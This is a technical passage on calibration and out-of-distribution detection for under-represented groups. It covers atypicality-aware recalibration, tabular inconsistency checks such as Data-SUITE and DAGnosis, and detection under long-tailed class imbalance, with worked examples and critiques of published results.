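Average calibration error can hide miscalibration in sparse regions. In an example from Xiong and colleagues, a model has 70% confidence in every prediction, but is right 50% of the time in sparse regions and 90% of the time in equally common dense ones. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0, although its confidence is off by 20 percentage points in both. They propose computing the error separately for each level of proximity to other data, which gives 0.2. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) searches the input space for regions of over- and underconfidence, without requiring the developer to name groups first.

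### Why overconfidence rises with atypicality

Yuksekgonul and colleagues prove the link for a simple model. Its inputs have d features drawn from a standard Gaussian. The probability of a positive label is σ(β·x), where σ converts the weighted sum of the features, β·x, into a probability. A developer estimates the weights β from n examples by logistic regression, which assumes this same form. Atypicality is half the squared distance from the centre, ‖x‖²/2.

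The theorem sorts inputs into equally large groups by atypicality. If n is large, d/n is small and the true weights are small, then average confidence exceeds average accuracy, and the excess is larger in each more atypical group. To a first approximation, the excess at confidence u is

C(u) × d/n

so halving the number of examples roughly doubles it. The estimated weights contain errors, and inputs far from the centre multiply those errors. Such inputs also tend to get more extreme predictions, and C(u) rises as confidence moves away from 50%.

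The proof establishes that rise only for confidence below about 73%. Most inputs fall in this range when the weights are small, but the errors that worry clinicians often come with much higher confidence. The theorem also assumes that the inputs form a single cluster and that one rule links features to labels. A minority group whose disease looks different violates both assumptions, and the model's errors on that group could be much larger than the theorem suggests.

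### Correcting the confidence

The usual remedy for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one number chosen on a calibration set. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that more atypical inputs needed a larger number, so a single value corrects some groups too little and others too much. Their atypicality-aware recalibration uses

log P_new(y | x) = φ(a(x)) × log P(y | x) + S_y + constant

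where φ is a quadratic function of atypicality, S_y is a correction for class y, and the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. On the most atypical fifth of ImageNet images, temperature scaling lowered the ResNet-50's ECE from 0.078 to 0.049, and the new method lowered it to 0.031. On CIFAR-100, it was no better than temperature scaling for the most atypical fifth, at 0.109 against 0.105.

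For the ImageNet-LT network, it raised accuracy on the rarest fifth of classes from 11% to 32% and lowered it on the most common fifth from 72% to 63%. Average accuracy rose from 44% to 50%, but this gain depends on the mix of classes in the test set. The training set had few images of rare classes, while the calibration and test sets had equal numbers of every class, so a correction that favours rare classes was bound to help. A clinic where rare diseases are as uncommon as in its training set should not expect the same improvement.

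The method also improved calibration and accuracy for a language model that classified reviews, questions and news articles. For this model, Yuksekgonul and colleagues measured a prompt's atypicality by how low a probability the model assigned to it. They also grouped inputs by atypicality and confidence and gave each group its own conformal threshold, as in Mondrian calibration. This improved coverage for atypical images, but with one of the two methods they tested, the average number of labels offered per image rose from 4.2 to 9.1.

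Later work has built on the idea. *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence* (2025) measures the density of the training data in features from separate pretrained networks. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) includes atypicality estimates among its measures for managing the risks of general-purpose AI.

### The skin-tone study

Yuksekgonul and colleagues then asked whether atypicality could help patients with underrepresented skin tones when the system has no record of their skin tone. They used Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of 16,577 clinical photographs with skin tones rated from 1 (lightest) to 6. A network sorted the photographs into nine types of condition. The calibration set had 1,950 images of tones 1 and 2, 1,509 of tones 3 and 4, 555 of tones 5 and 6, and 131 of unknown tone.

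They compared their method with ordinary temperature scaling and with temperature scaling fitted separately to each skin-tone group. Their method's accuracy in its worst group was 0.69, higher than the 0.63 that the other two methods reached in their best group. Its expected calibration error in its worst group was 0.072, close to the others' 0.062 in their best group. They suggest that the separate fits did poorly because some groups had too few calibration images.

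The accuracy figures are less impressive than they seem. Inflammatory conditions make up 10,886 of the 16,577 photographs, so a program that always answered "inflammatory" would be right about 66% of the time. The original network fell short of that baseline even in its best group, and recalibration raised the worst group to only about three points above it. Only 573 photographs show malignant melanoma, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether the network finds melanomas on dark skin.

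The comparison also can't show that atypicality caused the gain in accuracy. Temperature scaling never changes which class ranks first, so it cannot affect accuracy. The new method can change the top-ranked class through its class corrections S_y, which do not depend on atypicality. A fairer test would give all three methods the same class corrections. The calibration result is better evidence for the method, although the class corrections could have contributed to that too.

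### Wrong about origin, right about risk

A flag that is wrong about an input's origin can still be a useful warning about the prediction, as with the contest's unpigmented melanomas. If a detector flagged every image from the rarest fifth of ImageNet-LT's classes and the model deferred on them, every flag would be wrong about origin, but 89 of every 100 predictions withheld would have been wrong too.

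This complicates the remedy of giving each group its own threshold. Suppose a detector flags 40 of 100 ID patients in a small group, and the model would be wrong about 30% of those 40, while a dermatologist would be wrong about 15%. A separate threshold that cuts the flags to five spares 35 people a referral, but the model then diagnoses those 35 and gets about 10 wrong, when the dermatologist would have gotten about five wrong. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong diagnosis does compared with a needless wait.

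However, atypicality does not always indicate risk. *Enhancing Healthcare LLM Trust with Atypical Presentations Recalibration* (2024) had language models judge how atypical the cases in medical questions were, and found no clear correlation between those judgements and question difficulty. Most scores were high regardless of difficulty. A person can also be unusual in ways irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as having an uncommon tattoo beside a lesion.

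A developer who wants to catch errors can combine isolation with doubt between classes. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026) ranks inputs by how likely the model is to misclassify them, using both how close the top two classes are and how thin the data are around the input within its predicted class. To tell whether a detector's flags mark likely errors, the developer needs to know, for each group, the share of ID inputs flagged and the model's error rates on flagged and unflagged ID inputs. If flagged inputs are no more error-prone than unflagged ones, the flags only make the group wait longer. If they are much more error-prone, raising the threshold would hide the problem, and the group needs more training data or a better model.

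## Checking each feature against the others

When an input is a row in a table, such as a patient's age, sex and test results, a developer can check each value against the rest of the row. This can show a reviewer what is odd about the input, which a single score for the whole input does not. Many organisations already do this with rules such as "nobody under 16 is married". Dong, Sahri and colleagues, who built a data-checking system called DQuag, warn that automatically generated rules are often incomplete, can be too strict or too loose, and may miss errors in the relations among several features.

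Inconsistency detection learns from the training data how features relate to one another. For each feature, a model uses the rest of the row to predict an interval, and the row is inconsistent if at least one value lies outside its interval. For a retired widow who worked for 40 years, the interval for age might run from 58 to 90. An age of 17 would make the row inconsistent, even if many other people in the table are 17.

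### How Data-SUITE builds an interval

Seedat, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Data-SUITE*, build the intervals in three steps. They first double the training set with artificial rows, which they draw from a copula. This is a function C that describes how features vary together, separately from how each one varies alone:

F(x₁, …, x_d) = C(F₁(x₁), …, F_d(x_d))

Here F is the joint cumulative distribution of all d features and Fᵢ is the distribution of feature i. The paper uses a vine copula, which builds C from simple functions that each link two features. A table with 20 features needs 190 such functions.

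Next, principal component analysis compresses each row x into a shorter description f(x), with half as many numbers as there were features.

The last step predicts each feature from that description. A decision tree gᵢ gives a best guess for feature i, and a second model σᵢ estimates how far off the guess is likely to be. Each calibration row then gets the score

|xᵢ − gᵢ(f(x))| / σᵢ(x)

and the conformal rule picks the cut-off ε that gives 95% interval coverage. The interval for a new row is

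gᵢ(f(x)) ± ε σᵢ(x)

Suppose ε is 2 and the tree predicts an age of 40. The interval is 30 to 50 if the expected error is 5 years, but 0 to 80 if the expected error is 20 years.

The artificial rows can't supply missing information about a small group, because the copula learned from the same few members. They also weaken the conformal guarantee. Seedat and colleagues take their calibration set from the enlarged data, so the guarantee is exact only if the copula reproduces the real data's distribution exactly.

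In their own test, they added noise to half the rows of an artificial data set, and the intervals still contained the true value 96% of the time, compared with 90% without the compression. But the original data followed a three-dimensional bell curve, which a copula can fit easily, and real tables are rarely so regular.

### Outside the interval, or inside a wide one

Seedat and colleagues distinguish inconsistent rows from uncertain ones. An age of 70 is inconsistent with an interval of 30 to 50. It is consistent with an interval of 0 to 80, but so is almost any other age. They measure a feature's uncertainty as the width of its interval divided by the feature's full range, and average this over the row.

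On the artificial data, both properties helped predict errors. A simple regression model had a mean squared error of 0.889 on the whole test set, 0.197 on the 100 rows with the narrowest intervals, and 2.322 on the inconsistent rows. Its error on undisturbed data was 0.068.

Sparse data can cause either missed errors or false alarms for members of a small group. If the training set includes enough of them for the second model to learn that its predictions for them are often far off, it gives them wider intervals. The check then raises few false alarms about them but also misses typing errors in their records. If the group is almost absent from the training set, the model cannot learn this and may give its members the narrow intervals that suit everyone else. The check will then flag members whose records are correct.

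Checking more features also flags more rows by chance. If each of 20 intervals misses 5% of values and the misses are independent, 64% of ID rows will have at least one value outside its interval. Data-SUITE therefore uses a stricter definition than the one above, and calls a row inconsistent only if more than half of its values fall outside their intervals. This almost eliminates chance flags, but a row with one wrong value will usually pass.

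### Another country, biased data and a changing market

Seedat and colleagues tested whether interval width could identify unreliable predictions on real data. They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, and sorted the test rows by width. They then compared the forest's accuracy on the narrowest and widest 5% of rows, then 10%, and so on up to 100%. Their main measure is the average of these differences, and a higher value means width separates good predictions from bad ones more clearly.

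| Test | Training rows | Test rows | Data-SUITE | Best of six alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site | US prostate-cancer patients | UK prostate-cancer patients | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Biased data | half of Adult, a US census table | the other half | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Drift | Australian electricity market, 1996 to early 1997 | the same market, early 1997 to 1998 | 0.26 | 0.15 |

The forest predicted whether a patient would die, whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and whether the price of electricity would rise or fall. Data-SUITE did best in all three tests, although its lead in the cross-site test was small. On Adult, four of the six alternatives had negative values, which means the forest was more accurate on the rows they rated as uncertain.

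Even a perfect ordering, with every correct prediction ahead of every wrong one, can reach the value of 0.64 only if the forest's overall accuracy is between about 38% and 62%. Always predicting "$50,000 or less" would be right for about three-quarters of the people in the full Adult table. The test rows must therefore have been very different from the forest's training rows, and a developer with an ordinary split should expect a much smaller benefit.

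In the Adult dataset, Seedat and colleagues found that the typical person with narrow intervals was a younger, single white man, while the typical person with wide intervals was an older, married Black woman. A company that deferred on the widest intervals would withhold predictions mostly from people like her. Among the UK patients, those with wide intervals were sicker, with more coexisting illnesses and higher levels of PSA, a blood marker for prostate cancer. PSA levels looked similar overall in the two countries, so comparing averages would have missed this difference.

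Seedat and colleagues argue that the rows Data-SUITE flags are in-distribution, meaning within the range of the training data, because four ordinary outlier detectors flagged only 1% to 18% of them. That is weak evidence, since outlier detectors miss many out-of-distribution inputs. Two of the three tests also involve covariate shift, because the UK patients and later electricity prices come from different distributions than the training rows.

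### A graph of which features matter

A compressed row mixes all the features together, including the one under test. *DAGnosis* (Huynh, Berrevoets and colleagues, 2024), whose team includes all three Data-SUITE authors, objects to this. In most tables, each feature depends directly on only a few others, so the compressed row adds irrelevant ones. Compression also makes a flag hard to explain, because the reviewer can't trace an interval back to particular values.

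DAGnosis uses a directed acyclic graph, in which points are features and arrows are direct dependencies that never form a loop. An expert can draw the graph, or an algorithm can learn it from the training data. The method then predicts each feature only from its Markov boundary, the smallest set of features that, once known, leaves the others with no further information about it. This set contains the features with arrows into that feature, the features its arrows lead to, and any other features with arrows into those.

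In a small graph of patient features, age and outdoor work might both have arrows to sun damage. The Markov boundary of age is then sun damage and outdoor work. Outdoor work is included, despite having no direct link to age, because badly damaged skin suggests an older patient unless the patient works outdoors. If eye colour has no arrows, no prediction uses it.

The intervals come from conformalized quantile regression. Two models look at the Markov boundary and predict a low value q_lo and a high value q_hi for the feature. Each calibration row gets the score

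max(q_lo − xᵢ, xᵢ − q_hi)

which is positive if the value lies outside the predicted range and negative if it lies inside. The conformal rule again picks a cut-off ε from these scores, and the final interval runs from q_lo − ε to q_hi + ε. If the models predict an age of 35 to 60, a calibration patient aged 66 scores 6 and one aged 50 scores −10. With ε = 4, the interval becomes 31 to 64.

DAGnosis flags a row if any value falls outside its interval, so it needs much wider intervals than Data-SUITE. Huynh and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the total false-alarm target by the number of features. For a target of 10% and 20 features, each interval may miss 0.5% of in-distribution values. The chance that at least one interval misses can't exceed the sum of the 20 rates, so the total false-alarm rate stays within 10% even if the misses are related.

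### Results on artificial tables

Huynh and colleagues generated tables with 20 features from random graphs. They trained on 1,000 rows and tested on 10,000 clean rows and 10,000 rows in which they had changed how two features depended on the others. Their main measure was F1, which combines precision with the share of changed rows the check flagged and is 1 only if both are perfect. The table gives average F1 for nonlinear relations.

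| Arrows in the graph | Compressed row, as in Data-SUITE | All other features | Markov boundary from a learned graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| 20 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| 30 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| 40 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

In graphs with 10 arrows, most of the improvement came from leaving out irrelevant features, since replacing the compressed row with all the other features raised F1 by only 0.03. The benefit shrank as the graphs became denser and each feature was related to more of the others. When the relations were linear, DAGnosis led by only 0.02 to 0.04.

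In the 10-arrow test, the precision and detection rates imply that both methods raised false alarms on about 9% of clean rows, close to the 10% target. But DAGnosis missed 5% of inconsistent rows, while the compressed version missed 33%. Huynh and colleagues gave both methods the same kind of interval and the same rule of flagging a row if even one value fell outside its interval, so this is a fair test of compression, but it doesn't measure how well Data-SUITE as published would have done.

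A learned graph worked almost as well as the true one in these tests. With 100 features and 50 arrows, it gave an F1 of 0.79, compared with 0.49 for the compressed version. Huynh and colleagues also added, removed or reversed arrows in the true graph, and after 40 such edits, F1 was still 0.63. But the artificial tables were random samples from one fixed graph, and a graph learned from biased data can have more systematic errors.

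One experiment tested whether DAGnosis could locate an error, using a chain of four features, each depending on the one before, with only the last corrupted. In flagged rows, DAGnosis marked 1.05 features on average and the compressed version marked 3.48. The corrupted value had entered the compressed description, which shifted the intervals for all four features. In DAGnosis, it could affect only the checks on its own feature and the neighbouring one in the chain.

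### How many calibration rows the intervals need

The Bonferroni correction increases the amount of calibration data the method needs. At an error rate of α, the method needs at least 1/α − 1 calibration rows, because with fewer, every interval would be infinitely wide. That minimum is 19 rows at a 5% error rate and 199 at the 0.5% allowed for each of 20 features.

Huynh and colleagues set aside a fifth of their training rows for calibration. In the main test, that was 200 of 1,000, one more than the minimum. The cut-off ε for each feature was therefore the largest of the 200 scores, so a single badly predicted row determined the margin for everybody. If that row contains a typing error, the interval becomes too wide. Across different calibration sets, the actual error rate of one such interval averages 0.5%, with the middle 90% of cases falling between about 0.03% and 1.5%.

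| Features | Errors allowed per feature | Calibration rows needed | Training rows needed if a fifth are for calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14, as in Adult | 0.71% | 139 | 695 |
| 20 | 0.5% | 199 | 995 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 999 | 4,995 |
| 200 | 0.05% | 1,999 | 9,995 |

A test with 200 features used 20,000 rows, which is ample. Huynh and colleagues do not state how many rows they used for the test with 100 features, but its precision implies a false-alarm rate of about 9%, so they probably had enough. With only 200 calibration rows, the largest-score rule would have flagged nearly 40% of the clean rows in that test if the features' errors were independent.

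Separate intervals for each group would require many more rows. If a group supplies 1% of rows and the table has 20 features, the developer needs about 19,900 calibration rows to include 199 from the group, or 99,500 training rows at the same split. The models that predict q_lo and q_hi have a similar problem. If a developer sets them to exclude the most extreme 0.25% of values on each side, only about two of 800 training rows lie beyond each limit, and a group with 40 of those rows will probably have none there. The conformal step corrects the resulting error on average, but not within the group.

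A developer could lower the minimum number of calibration rows by calibrating one number per row. They would put the 20 scores on a common scale, keep only the largest, and set a single conformal threshold on it. A 10% target then needs nine calibration rows, and the largest score still shows which feature is oddest. The threshold would be very unstable with nine rows but fairly steady with 200. The method depends on the common scale, and a feature with occasional extreme values could account for most of the flags.

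### Low-income women as the planted inconsistency

Huynh and colleagues used the Adult dataset to test whether deferring on flagged rows improves the remaining predictions. They split the men equally between the training and test sets. They put all the women who earned more than $50,000 in the training set, and added women who earned less to the test set, a thousand at a time. The method was supposed to flag the rows for these lower-earning women.

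These training data include no low-income women, so a random forest trained on them could easily learn to associate being a woman with a high income. Flagging low-income women would prevent many wrong predictions. But about nine in ten women in the full Adult table earn $50,000 or less, so the test treats ordinary women as inconsistent with a training set that contains only unusual ones. A flag is therefore evidence of a fault in the training data.

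DAGnosis missed more than half of the women it was meant to flag. Women made up nearly a third of the test set with 5,000 low-income women, but a chart in *DAGnosis* shows that flagged women and flagged men each made up at most a little over 12% of all rows. The method did flag more women than the compressed version, and a similar number of men.

Huynh and colleagues also compared DAGnosis with three ordinary outlier detectors, including isolation forest, after setting every method to flag the same number of rows.

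| Method | Share of its flags that DAGnosis also raised | Accuracy on unflagged rows |
|---|---|---|
| DAGnosis | – | 0.701 |
| Isolation forest | 0.38 | 0.689 |
| SUOD | 0.45 | 0.679 |
| COPOD | 0.35 | 0.654 |

The low overlap confirms that the check finds different rows. Accuracy is only 1.2 percentage points higher than with isolation forest, and the forest still got three in ten of the accepted cases wrong.

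The design of the test also makes accuracy on the remaining rows a poor measure of success. Every woman in the test set had a low income, and the men in both sets came from the same distribution. A rule that flagged every woman and no men would have caught all the planted cases with no false alarms and without a graph or intervals, but it would also have denied every woman a prediction. A second test, on credit-card customers in Taiwan, has the same problem. Every woman in its training set had defaulted on a payment, and the women to be flagged had not.

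### The woman from Peru

One of the women DAGnosis flagged was a married, white, 49-year-old machine operator from Peru. It flagged her country of origin, whose Markov boundary was race, sex, age, marital status, relationship and occupation. Huynh and colleagues traced the flag to the training data, where every female machine operator came from the United States. The compressed version did not flag her.

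The flag could have protected her. The forest got her income wrong, and since every woman in the test set earned $50,000 or less, it must have predicted more than that. An agency using that prediction to decide whether she qualified for financial help might have turned her down. A deferral would have let a caseworker check her actual income.

The same flag could also burden her. It directs the caseworker to her country of origin, which was correct, so she might have to prove where she was born while her application waited. Huynh and colleagues suggest that locating an inconsistency can guide data collection, but a developer who took this flag literally would collect more data on Peruvians. The training set mainly lacked low-income women of every origin, which no check on a single row can reveal.

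Such a flag can arise even when the training set is unbiased. Suppose that one in 50 female machine operators came from Peru and that a random training sample contained 20 female machine operators. About two times out of three, none of the 20 would be Peruvian. The interval would then be based on a sample that probably lacked Peruvians by chance, and a Peruvian operator who later applied could be flagged as a result.

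Intervals are also poorly suited to countries, which have no natural order. DAGnosis treats every feature as a number, so a developer must give each country a code. If the codes are alphabetical, an interval that includes both Mexico and the United States also includes Peru, whether or not any Peruvians were in the training data. Whether the check flags a person can then depend on the spelling of a country's name. Predicting a set of plausible countries instead of an interval would avoid this.

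Huynh and colleagues recognise that inconsistency detection must not create additional bias, and offer two safeguards, which are the developers' usual assumption that the training set is representative and the conformal guarantee that limits false alarms. Neither safeguard applies to their Adult test, where the training set was deliberately unrepresentative and the test rows came from a different distribution. Even when the guarantee holds, it limits only the average rate of false alarms, so the rate for a small group can be much higher.

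### Work from 2025 and 2026

Instead of deferring, a system can replace the suspect value and predict anyway. *Conformal Prediction with Cellwise Outliers* (2025) describes a method that detects odd values, replaces them with plausible ones and then gives a prediction interval. One version guarantees that the interval contains the true outcome with probability at least 1 − 2α, or 90% at α = 0.05, provided that the detector catches every outlying value. This could work well for a typing error. For the woman from Peru, however, the likely replacement would be the United States, so the system would overwrite a true value with the majority's and no person would review the case.

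Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *uLEAD-TabPFN*, cite DAGnosis and extend the general idea to larger tables. They compress each row into a set of learned features and predict each of these from the others, using TabPFN. This is a model that its developers trained on many artificial tables, and it can make predictions for a new table from a few example rows without further training. For p learned features with values zⱼ, predictions μⱼ and expected variances σⱼ², the score is

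(1/p) Σⱼ (zⱼ − μⱼ)² / σⱼ²

A deviation of 2 adds 4/4 = 1 to the sum when the expected variance is 4, and 4/0.25 = 16 when it is 0.25. People in a group that varies a lot should therefore get fewer false alarms, if the model has seen enough of them to estimate the variance.

Lu and colleagues tested their method against 26 others on 57 data sets. It had the best average rank on tables with a medium or large number of features. On the largest, its average AUROC was about 2.8% higher than the best competitor's. They criticise earlier methods, including DAGnosis, for largely overlooking uncertainty. This is not quite fair to DAGnosis, because its intervals can widen where values are harder to predict. Unlike DAGnosis, their method does not show which original value is wrong when a learned feature deviates by a large amount, and its score comes without a conformal limit on false alarms.

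When the training set is too large for TabPFN to use in full, Lu and colleagues sort its rows into 100 clusters and take an equal number of examples from each. This could help a small group that forms its own cluster, because it then supplies as many examples as a large cluster does. It doesn't help a small group whose members are scattered among other clusters.

*LLM as Detector* (2026) applies the same principle with a language model, which looks for broken dependencies in tables using information in the prompt, instead of training a separate model for each table. *XION* (2026) applies it to network traffic. It learns how the features of normal traffic depend on one another, then counts how many of those relations each new connection violates. The count helps a security analyst because many violations at once are harder to explain as chance than a single one, which may be a quirk of one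 program.

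## Rare classes mistaken for unknown ones

Rare classes also cause errors in detectors that don't measure distance to the training examples. Many data sets are long-tailed, meaning a few head classes supply most of the examples and many tail classes have only a few each. A detector trained on such data tends to flag ID inputs from tail classes as OOD and to accept OOD inputs that the classifier mistakes for members of a head class.

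In *Partial and Asymmetric Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured how much detection worsens when a network trains on CIFAR10-LT, a reduced CIFAR-10 whose most common class has 5,000 training images and whose rarest has 50. Softmax's AUROC fell from 0.859 with the full training data to 0.723 with CIFAR10-LT. The AUROC of outlier exposure, which trains the network to be unsure about a set of example outliers, fell from 0.967 to 0.899. Some of this drop could come from having less data, since CIFAR10-LT has about a quarter as many images.

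Comparing classes within one network avoids that problem. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition with Calibrated Outlier Class Learning*, Miao, Pang and colleagues (2023) found that outlier exposure separated classes from OOD images with an AUROC of 0.960 for head classes but only 0.826 for tail classes. On CIFAR100-LT, which has 100 classes, the figures were 0.844 and 0.641.

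Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024) counted the false alarms and missed OOD images for three detectors in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection on Imbalanced Data Distribution*. Most false alarms were on images from tail classes, and the classifier assigned most of the missed OOD images to head classes.

### How unequal frequencies move the boundary

A classifier's probability for a class depends on how well the input fits the class and on how common the class was in training. Suppose a network reduces each image to one number. The numbers for a common disease follow a bell curve centred on 0, and those for a rare disease follow one centred on 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. A detector flags an image if the higher of the two class probabilities is below 0.95.

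| | Equally common diseases | Frequencies of 99% and 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary between the diseases | 2.00 | 3.15 |
| Values that the detector flags | 1.26 to 2.74 | 2.41 to 3.88 |
| Flag rate, common disease | 10% | 0.8% |
| Flag rate, rare disease | 10% | 40% |
| OOD image at 2 | flagged (probability 0.50) | accepted as the common disease (probability 0.99) |

The diseases look the same in both columns, but the classifier now assigns part of the rare disease's region to the common one. The detector therefore flags many more rare-disease images and accepts an OOD image halfway between the two diseases. The classifier's probabilities are correct for ID images, since an ID image at 2 is 99% likely to show the common disease. The detector errs because it treats that probability as a measure of familiarity.

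Real networks also learn poor features for tail classes. When Wang and colleagues plotted the features of a network trained on CIFAR10-LT, the tail classes horse and ship overlapped heavily with OOD images, while airplanes and cars stayed separate. Adding any one of three standard corrections for class imbalance to outlier exposure did not help. AUROC was 0.893 to 0.896 with a correction and 0.899 without one.

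### The bias term

Liu and colleagues tried to calculate how far class imbalance shifts a detector's output. Their method, ImOOD, starts from a detector that estimates P(i | x), the probability that input x is ID. Write P(y | x, i) for the classifier's probability of class y, P(y) for that class's share of the training data, and K for the number of classes. The label "bal" marks what each probability would be if all classes were equally common. By Bayes' rule,

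P(y | x) = P(x | y) P(y) / P(x)

P_bal(y | x) = P_bal(x | y) (1/K) / P_bal(x)

Liu and colleagues assume that P_bal(x) = P(x). Dividing the second equation by the first then gives

P_bal(y | x) = γ_y(x) P(y | x) / P(y)

γ_y(x) = P_bal(x | y) / (K P(x | y))

Since P(y | x) = P(y | x, i) P(i | x), adding up over the classes gives

P_bal(i | x) = β(x) P(i | x)

β(x) = Σ_y γ_y(x) P(y | x, i) / P(y)

The bias term β(x) is 1 when the classes are already balanced. Otherwise it is larger for inputs that the classifier assigns to rare classes, whose 1/P(y) is high. (The atypicality of a class, −log P(y), is the logarithm of the same quantity.)

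Take two classes with shares of 0.99 and 0.01, and set γ to 1/2. For a tail-class input to which the classifier gives a tail probability of 0.6,

β = ½ (0.4/0.99 + 0.6/0.01) ≈ 30

For an OOD input with a head probability of 0.95,

β = ½ (0.95/0.99 + 0.05/0.01) ≈ 3

The correction therefore favours the tail input by a factor of ten, which should reduce both kinds of error. But if the detector had given each input a 0.4 probability of being in-distribution, the corrected values would be about 12 and 1.2, and a probability cannot exceed 1.

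The assumption that P_bal(x) = P(x) causes this problem. If a rare disease becomes more common, images that look like it must become more common too. When only the class frequencies change and the share of OOD inputs stays the same, β multiplies the odds that an input is ID instead of the probability:

P_bal(i | x) / (1 − P_bal(i | x)) = β(x) P(i | x) / (1 − P(i | x))

The two probabilities of 0.4 then become 0.95 and 0.67. The OOD input also looks more familiar than before, so the developer would have to reset the threshold.

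### What the learned γ captures

Liu and colleagues keep the product and have the network learn γ during training. They use β to adjust the detector's training loss. To reach the same loss, the detector must then give tail-class images a higher ID score and OOD images that resemble head classes a lower one. They add a separate penalty whenever β(x)P(i | x) exceeds 1. After training, they discard γ and β and use only the detector.

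Their experiments on CIFAR10-LT test the derivation. Removing images from some classes makes those classes rarer but doesn't change what they look like, so P_bal(x | y) should equal P(x | y) and γ should be the constant 1/K.

| Treatment of γ | AUROC |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.9006 |
| Constant | 0.8975 |
| Learned for each class | 0.9204 |
| Learned for each class and input | 0.9223 |

A constant γ made detection slightly worse, while a learned one clearly improved it. Liu and colleagues explain that a network is trained on too few tail images to learn how varied a tail class is. It therefore overestimates the density of the images it was trained on, which lowers γ for tail classes. The learned γ was indeed lower for tail classes than for head classes.

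The faulty assumption about P(x) would also produce this pattern. Without that assumption, γ would have to equal P(x) / (K P_bal(x)), which is small for inputs that balancing makes more common. For the tail input in the example, γ would be about 0.04 instead of 0.5. Training cannot show which explanation is right, because the only loss aimed at γ is the penalty for exceeding 1. The learned γ is therefore better seen as a limit on an excessive correction than as a measure of how poorly the network knows a class. Comparing it with the odds formula, which needs no learned γ, would show whether γ does more than limit the correction.

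Developers who cannot retrain a detector can still get part of the benefit. Multiplying a trained detector's output by β with a constant γ raised AUROC from 0.9006 to 0.9034, and using a γ curve taken from another trained model raised it to 0.9086. The product can exceed 1, but this does not affect AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores.

### PASCL, COCL and ImOOD compared

Wang and colleagues' own method, PASCL, changes the features by pulling images of the same tail class together and pushing them away from other tail classes and from example outliers. It leaves out head classes, which are easier to separate, and does not pull the outliers together, because they have little in common. A second stage retrains the final layer and the normalisation layers on ID images alone to improve classification.

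COCL, from Miao and colleagues, adds an outlier class to the classifier. It learns a typical feature vector for each tail class and pushes the outliers away from head classes. At inference, it also lowers the logits of head classes. The full method raised tail-class accuracy on ImageNet-LT from 8% to 28%, and most of that gain came from lowering the logits.

ImOOD changes the detector's loss, so developers can combine it with either method. The table gives AUROCs from Liu and colleagues.

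| Method | CIFAR10-LT | CIFAR100-LT | ImageNet-LT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 0.898 | 0.729 | 0.663 |
| PASCL | 0.910 | 0.733 | 0.680 |
| COCL | 0.933 | 0.783 | 0.739 |
| PASCL with ImOOD | 0.929 | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| COCL with ImOOD | 0.936 | 0.785 | 0.758 |

Adding ImOOD to COCL made little difference on the two CIFAR sets but helped more on ImageNet-LT. The hardest OOD images for CIFAR100-LT come from CIFAR-10, and adding ImOOD to PASCL did not help detect them. AUROC fell from 0.623 to 0.615.

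The detector with the best AUROC on ImageNet-LT had an FPR95 of 74.96%. Wang and colleagues use FPR95 for a false-alarm rate, while Miao and colleagues use it for a miss rate. For PASCL on CIFAR10-LT, these rates are 33.4% and 42.9% respectively. Liu and colleagues mix the two in one column of their CIFAR table, so those results are not comparable. For ImageNet-LT, they reran COCL themselves and took PASCL's figures from Wang and colleagues, so the 74.96% is probably a false-alarm rate. If so, the detector would have to flag three-quarters of the ID images to catch 95% of the OOD images.

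### The outliers used in training

PASCL, COCL and ImOOD all train on example outliers. For ImageNet-LT, these are 517,711 images from 500 classes in a larger version of ImageNet. The OOD test images come from 1,000 other classes in the same collection, so the training outliers closely resemble the test outliers. A detector used in a hospital would not have this advantage.

Liu and colleagues also trained ImOOD with artificial outliers on another long-tailed version of ImageNet. Its AUROC ranged from 0.728 to 0.862 on four OOD sets. This was 0.03 to 0.04 higher than an earlier method on three of the sets and about 0.01 higher on the fourth.

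*Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalized Outlier Distribution Adaptation* (Miao, 2024) reports that example outliers often differ from the true OOD inputs, especially when classes are imbalanced. Its method updates the detector during use with the inputs it flags. This could make the detector worse if many of those inputs are really from tail classes, so the method also trains the network to give head and tail classes more even energy scores. *EAT* (Wei, Wang and Zhang, 2023) uses several outlier classes instead of one, and pastes tail-class images onto outlier images so that the network learns to ignore the background.

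### Whether the target should be balanced

These benchmarks, like the recalibration test on ImageNet-LT, use equal numbers of test images from every class, so a detector that does well on them may not work well in a clinic, where rare diseases make up few of the cases.

Suppose a clinic sees 10,000 in-distribution patients, of whom 100 have a rare disease. Detector A flags 3% of the common cases and 40% of the rare ones, for a total of 337 false alarms. Detector B flags 6% and 15%, for a total of 609, almost twice as many. On a test with equal numbers of common and rare cases, however, B has the lower false-alarm rate, at 10.5% compared with 21.5% for A.

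B could still be the right choice if a delay is dangerous for patients with the rare disease. The justification would then be the harm each error causes, and equal class sizes match that harm only by accident. A developer could instead weight each error by its harm.

The training frequencies can also be wrong for the clinic. A specialist hospital may see a disease far more often than its share of the training set suggests. The developer can then replace the balanced target 1/K with q_y, the share of class y among the ID inputs that the hospital expects:

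β(x) = Σ_y (q_y / P(y)) P(y | x, i)

This again multiplies the odds. If the hospital's mix matches the training data, β is 1 and no correction is needed.

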